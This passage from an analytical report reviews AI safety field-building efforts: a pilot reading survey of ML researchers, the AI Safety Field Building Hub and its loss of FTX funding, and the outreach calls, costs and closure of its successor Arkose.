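A second commenter replied with alarm that a method for making people receptive works equally well for false and true claims, so anyone who selects arguments for their appeal loses a safeguard against being wrong. The first commenter answered that they had never proposed saying anything untrue and would be happy for someone who dismissed AI risk to use the same approach on them. They also thought suggesting a topic was more respectful than pushing a conclusion, because the listener stays free to decide that the speaker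 is mistaken. They agreed to remove the comparison with propaganda. A third person thought it fine to adjust tone, timing and length as long as nobody misled the reader.

The distinction between topic and conclusion is good, but it depends on the reader knowing why someone chose the topic. Participants in the pilot were in a fair position to judge. Gates thought they could easily tell that the organisers supported safety work, and they read Carlsmith and Cotra as well as the milder pieces. A larger programme that kept only the favourites would give its readers less of the case to examine. The agreement ratings are a partial check, since expert agreement is some evidence that a claim is right. But Gates and Burns asked whether readers agreed with each piece as a whole, so they can't tell which claims readers accepted.

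### Attitudes afterwards, and the case for a larger survey

Gates also reported that, of the 28 participants, two seemed highly interested in alignment once they had finished, six more seemed fairly interested, and two seemed "actively aggravated". Gates gave an alternative count of three aggravated people out of 30, which probably includes people who completed only part of the survey. These are the organisers' impressions, and Gates published no matching figures from before the reading, so some participants may already have been interested.

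The sample is too small to support much planning. Two of the 28 researchers were highly interested, or 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 23%. Eight were at least fairly interested, or 29%, with a range of about 15% to 47% (95% Wilson intervals, calculated for this report). With 1,000 completed surveys, Gates might have found anywhere from about 20 to 230 highly interested researchers, and the same range of aggravated ones.

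The survey could be worth expanding because it doesn't depend on one gifted interviewer, and Gates had already prepared some of the logistics for a larger version. Interesting eight people while annoying two could be reasonable if the interest leads to research and the annoyance fades. But the strongest result, two highly interested participants, was expensive. The 28 participants spent about 140 paid hours in total, or 70 for each of those two, and nobody knows whether either went on to do anything. The interviews took under an hour each, and 12 of the 82 people who answered the follow-up reported a new action, though that question measured something different.

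An annoyed researcher may also tell a whole laboratory that safety advocates are unserious, and Gates was trying to improve the field's reputation as well as find recruits. At least one participant reported discussing the survey at NeurIPS, even though few people had received it. Gates called the ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before continuing. The loss of the Hub's funding would have prevented expansion at that point anyway.

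Gates planned substantial changes to the survey but did not publish a new design. A useful one would repeat the same questions about risk before the reading, after it, and some months later, when it would also include questions about whether participants had read further or started a project. Each person would get a random selection of pieces, including one unrelated to safety, to separate the effect of a text from the effect of being paid to think about AI for an afternoon. Field's later experiment did some of this with much shorter passages. A new survey would also need to include follow-up with people who quit, since they may be the most irritated. Measuring a 7% rate of aggravation to within about three percentage points would take roughly 280 completions, ten times as many as the pilot had.

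Gates particularly wanted to test *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which appeared a little too late for the pilot. In it, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively. Their conclusion is close to the one participants had disliked in Cotra's essay, but they wrote for machine-learning researchers and published at ICLR, one of the conferences from which Gates and Burns had drawn their participants. Comparing the two pieces would have helped to show how much participants objected to the claim and how much to its presentation.

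## Running the Hub, closing it, and trying again as Arkose

By July 2022, someone who wanted to try AI safety research could apply to several programmes that provided a mentor, a project and money. Gates saw nothing similar for people who wanted to do field-building. They had to invent projects, find collaborators and build a track record before anyone would fund them. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates offered these people projects, mentoring and pay, and invited other organisations to send in ideas they had no time to carry out.

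### The plan

Gates expected the Hub to have most of its effect indirectly, by making the research community more sympathetic to AI safety. The Hub lasted only six months, and results of that kind take years to appear.

The jobs were remote contracts on particular projects. They paid about $30 to $40 an hour, or $60,000 to $80,000 a year, and Gates was willing to discuss higher pay. Gates reviewed each contract after two months and wanted at least ten hours of work a week for eight weeks. Applicants needed to have read the main texts of a technical course on AI safety, or to have a plan for reading them. Some hires would take over a project completely and raise their own money for it with Gates's help, while others would stay under Gates's supervision.

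The offer to newcomers was hard to reconcile with Gates's worry about doing harm. Gates thought several of the top projects could backfire if someone handled researchers badly, and so planned to be restrictive about hiring and training. One-on-one outreach was first on the list, but Gates called it the riskiest project there and said they might quickly decide it was a bad idea. The work called for excellent knowledge of AI safety, tact about status and, preferably, academic or industry credentials, a combination that few people new to field-building have.

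### What came of it

| Planned in July 2022 | Position in February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Analyse and publish the interviews | Finished, with a website, 72 more transcripts, the quantitative report and the interactive guide |
| Send researchers safety arguments to review | A pilot reading survey with 28 participants |
| Train others to hold one-on-one conversations | A couple of promising candidates, but no programme |
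| Pair safety researchers with other AI researchers | Some early interest; Gates had no time for it |
| Take on projects from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, such as conference workshops and Chinese translations | None, though Gates referred some people to the Center |
| Help with field-building inside OpenAI and DeepMind | Dropped, because the companies mostly needed insiders |
| Help to get a film about AI safety made | Dropped, because Gates met nobody pursuing the full-length feature they hoped for |

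The Hub finished the projects that Gates had already begun or knew well, and almost none of the others. It also commissioned some shorter pieces, including a list of alignment organisations and a summary of forecasts about AGI as of October 2022. In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates thanks 15 people besides the main collaborators for data work, copy-editing and operations. Gates also did much of the writing, analysis and administration.

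Gates says the Hub failed at two of its main stated aims. The first was to take on projects the community suggested. Gates rarely found other people's ideas more appealing than their own, which they called "perhaps unsurprising in retrospect". Gates was also busy, and knew few people they would happily hand a whole project to. They matched one or two suggestions with somebody ready to do the work.

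The other was mentoring. Gates found the cycle of hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and preferred to work with a few colleagues whose skills and outlook were close to their own. Most of Gates's working relationships were therefore with near-equals, or involved judging someone's work more than teaching them.

Both explanations suggest that the Hub's design didn't suit its founder. A hub of this kind needs someone who enjoys managing other people's projects, and Gates liked doing the work directly. Neither explanation reveals much about whether the gap Gates had identified was real, or whether a different director could have filled it.

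### The FTX money

The Hub's main funder was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Sam Bankman-Fried had founded. The fund opened in February 2022 and in June reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, concerned AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It had also given more than 100 people budgets to make grants on its behalf, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

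On 31 October Gates was still encouraging people to apply to the Hub. Ten days later the FTX Future Fund's team resigned, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and on 12 November Gates stopped hiring, three and a half months after the Hub began recruiting.

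Grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to demand the return of some earlier payments so that creditors can share the money. These demands are known as clawbacks. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy are the most exposed, but the estate can sometimes recover payments from the previous two years, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Grantees therefore had a reason not to spend the money they still held. Gates mentions clawbacks only as something they had learned about from other people that winter, and reports no demand against the Hub. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post from January 2025, the two-year deadline for court claims passed in November 2024. After that, recipients should have been safe unless the estate had already sued them or they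 had agreed to extend the deadline.

The Hub also had money from Stanford, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Gates did not say in the retrospective how much any of them gave. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $9,900 for Gates in February 2022, but that grant was for the interview study. Replacing the lost money would have been difficult. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such work, and by the new standard it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

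### How much the lost money explains

The collapse of FTX ended the Hub's hiring and Gates's plans for growth. The Hub continued its existing projects for more than two and a half months and closed as its FTX money ran out. So the collapse seems to have prevented future work more than it interrupted work in progress.

Gates attributes much of the rest to personal fit. They found field-building draining, particularly when they thought about its impact, and had tried "lots of pivots" to make the job sustainable before FTX failed. Their reasons for not mentoring people or adopting outside projects were also unrelated to money. With secure funding, the Hub would probably have become a smaller group doing Gates's own projects.

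This is Gates's own account, written soon after the events. The two causes are also not completely separate, because the hub could hire for only three and a half months, which left little time to find a manager who liked the parts of the job that Gates disliked. Gates had planned, for example, to hire a senior assistant to work across all the projects. But the explanation is unflattering enough to be credible, since Gates could easily have blamed FTX for everything.

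### The missing impact assessment

Gates wanted to count the people who became interested enough to do alignment research because of the outreach, but never tried to. Gates called impact assessments "so correct and good" but said they were "basically too lazy to do one or figure out how".

They offered instead the results of the interview follow-up and the organisers' impressions of the people who finished the reading survey. Neither is a count of new alignment researchers. Gates could have taken a useful first step with very little effort by writing again to the 12 interviewees who had reported a new action and asking what it was.

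Gates also argued that counting individuals would miss part of the Hub's value, because much of its output resembled research that had not been peer reviewed. Field's later use of the transcripts gives this some support. But helping other people who study or practise outreach serves Gates's goal only indirectly, and it matters little if the outreach itself doesn't work.

### Arkose

Gates proposed a narrower successor and named it Arkose, partly so that another group could use the Hub's more ambitious name. Arkose would run surveys and perhaps interviews with machine-learning researchers, but would not mentor newcomers or take public suggestions. Gates hoped to run a version of the survey in China. They also asked where researchers should go after a first introduction to alignment, and wanted reading lists that started from each researcher's own subfield.

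Gates planned to pause for two to five months and apply for grants, and expected their return to depend on how easy and continuous funding was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose's general support. Six advisers scored applications for two funders, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Their procedure favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the award doesn't show that all six thought highly of Arkose.

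Calls began in December 2023, and conversations rather than surveys became the main activity. In mid-2024 Arkose announced that Victoria Brook would succeed Gates as executive director. Gates stayed on as an adviser with the title of president and went to work for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

By June 2025 Arkose had spoken to 311 machine-learning professionals. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. Calls began with an introduction to catastrophic risks from AI, then covered research directions close to the person's expertise and specific jobs, grants or courses. Arkose could introduce people to 41 expert advisers, and 114 participants set goals that it later followed up on. It also published a list of papers and a list of opportunities.

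This was a sensible response to the interviews, since it offered much of what interested researchers had told Gates they lacked. The pitch had changed in the same direction. In answers on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Arkose said it told professors about funds currently open to them and often stressed that AI safety was a serious field whose work could win grants and appear at top conferences.

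### Whom the calls reached

Arkose found 179 of its callers by emailing authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It judged that 46% of them had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% were largely unfamiliar with it, which makes about 127 newcomers. Most of the other callers already knew more, and many came through organisations such as MATS, which trains safety researchers, or 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Newcomers were probably a minority of the people Arkose spoke to, although it said it focused on them.

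The emails had a response rate of 2.3%, even lower than the under 5% that Gates remembered from the interviews. Arkose sent 200 to 500 a week, which would total between 15,000 and 40,000 if it kept that up for the whole period. It personalised them only coarsely, for example by whether the person worked in academia or industry. Arkose's feedback came from people who had accepted a call, so it can't show whether the emails put off any of the far larger number who ignored them.

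### What "accelerated" means

Arkose's main result was that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback, so the confirmed share is about 41% of everyone who had a call, or roughly 126 people. The true share could be anywhere from 41% to 89%, depending on how many of those who didn't respond felt the same way. People who found a call pointless are probably less likely to give feedback.

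Most of the reported gains were small. Of the 86 people who had answered the question by mid-2024, about 53 expected the call to put them up to three months further ahead, 12 expected to gain three to twelve months, and three reported a significant change of trajectory.

They were also making predictions, because Arkose asked them straight after the call. Those predictions may be unreliable, since expressed interest had not predicted action among Gates's interviewees, but Arkose's callers had more practical help and may well have done better. Arkose sent another form after six months and said that respondents reported a variety of concrete actions. It withheld individual successes to protect people's privacy, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to judge how substantial they were.

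Acceleration also differs from what Gates had wanted to count. A call could bring forward the start of someone already applying to safety programmes by two months, but a professor who had never heard of the field might never have started without the call, so it is unclear what the two months would be measured against. The overall percentage mixes the two groups. A handful of professors who would otherwise have stayed out could matter more than a hundred small accelerations, yet they would barely change the percentage.

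### What a call cost

In a 2025 public appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining reserves would fund another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Excluding the reserves, that is about $250 to $670 a call. If 41% of the people on those calls again confirmed an acceleration, each confirmed case would cost about $620 to $1,640.

The forecast was optimistic. Arkose had held 311 calls in about 19 months, or a little under 200 a year. At that pace, the $200,000 alone would have been roughly $1,000 a call, and even the low end of the forecast required a pace 50% faster. If Arkose received and spent all of the $683,000 from 2023, that would be roughly $2,200 for each of the 311 calls, although some of the money would have gone on setting up the organisation and its public resources, and there may have been other donors.

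Even the higher figures could be a bargain. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor's involvement forward by one to three months, and a few thousand dollars is not much for that much of a senior researcher's attention. So the case depends much less on the price than on whether professors actually got involved sooner.

### The closure

Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to all the major funders interested in this work and several minor ones. Some said it fell just short of their bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed it in 2023, lists no grant to Arkose in its 2024 or 2025 rounds. The appeal on Manifund drew an offer of $8,000, on the condition that the total came close to the target. Arkose had little money left and almost no feedback from funders to act on, so it decided to close rather than remake itself to suit them.

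When a commenter asked why good survey results had not persuaded funders, Brook stressed that she could only guess and that there were probably several factors. She suggested that funders might see approaching senior people as risky, because poor outreach could leave them less interested in AI safety. The funders may equally have found the feedback thin. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the next group to try this will not know which problem to fix.

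Some funders still valued field-building after the Hub closed. In March 2026, Asya Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) that it was still badly underrated. Bergal, who had earlier chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, works on the team that funds such projects at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal's argument starts from the idea that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem has roughly doubled their own contribution. This holds only if persuasion works often enough to justify the time, and Bergal's main evidence that it does is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to.

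When asked without prompting for the four most important influences on their careers, 25% of respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. The table has no separate entry for personal contact, and its entry for 80,000 Hours combines the organization's individual advice calls with its many publications. But Bergal thinks events work partly by letting newcomers talk to professionals, ideally one-on-one, and several career stories in the post include such a conversation. Neel Nanda, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls that a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him to stop waiting for certainty and introduced him to people doing the work.

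But Nanda was a student who already knew about AI safety, and his case resembles Arkose's referrals more than its cold emails. The survey can't give a success rate for either, because it started with people who had entered the field or were close to it and so leaves out anyone who took a call and then did nothing. Bergal also warns that many respondents came through field-building organisations, that they knew who was running it, and that the survey mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, before Arkose existed.

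Bergal writes that such work can do harm, including by alienating potential sympathisers, which is the danger Brook suspected funders had in mind, but judges that the benefits have been much larger. The post also calls for new programmes, including some for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and introductory workshops for academics. These audiences are close to Arkose's, but the programmes would meet in person and in groups. One of the team's existing grantees is FAR.AI's events programme. Gates went on to lead that programme's content, then became head of content at another organisation, Humans in Control.
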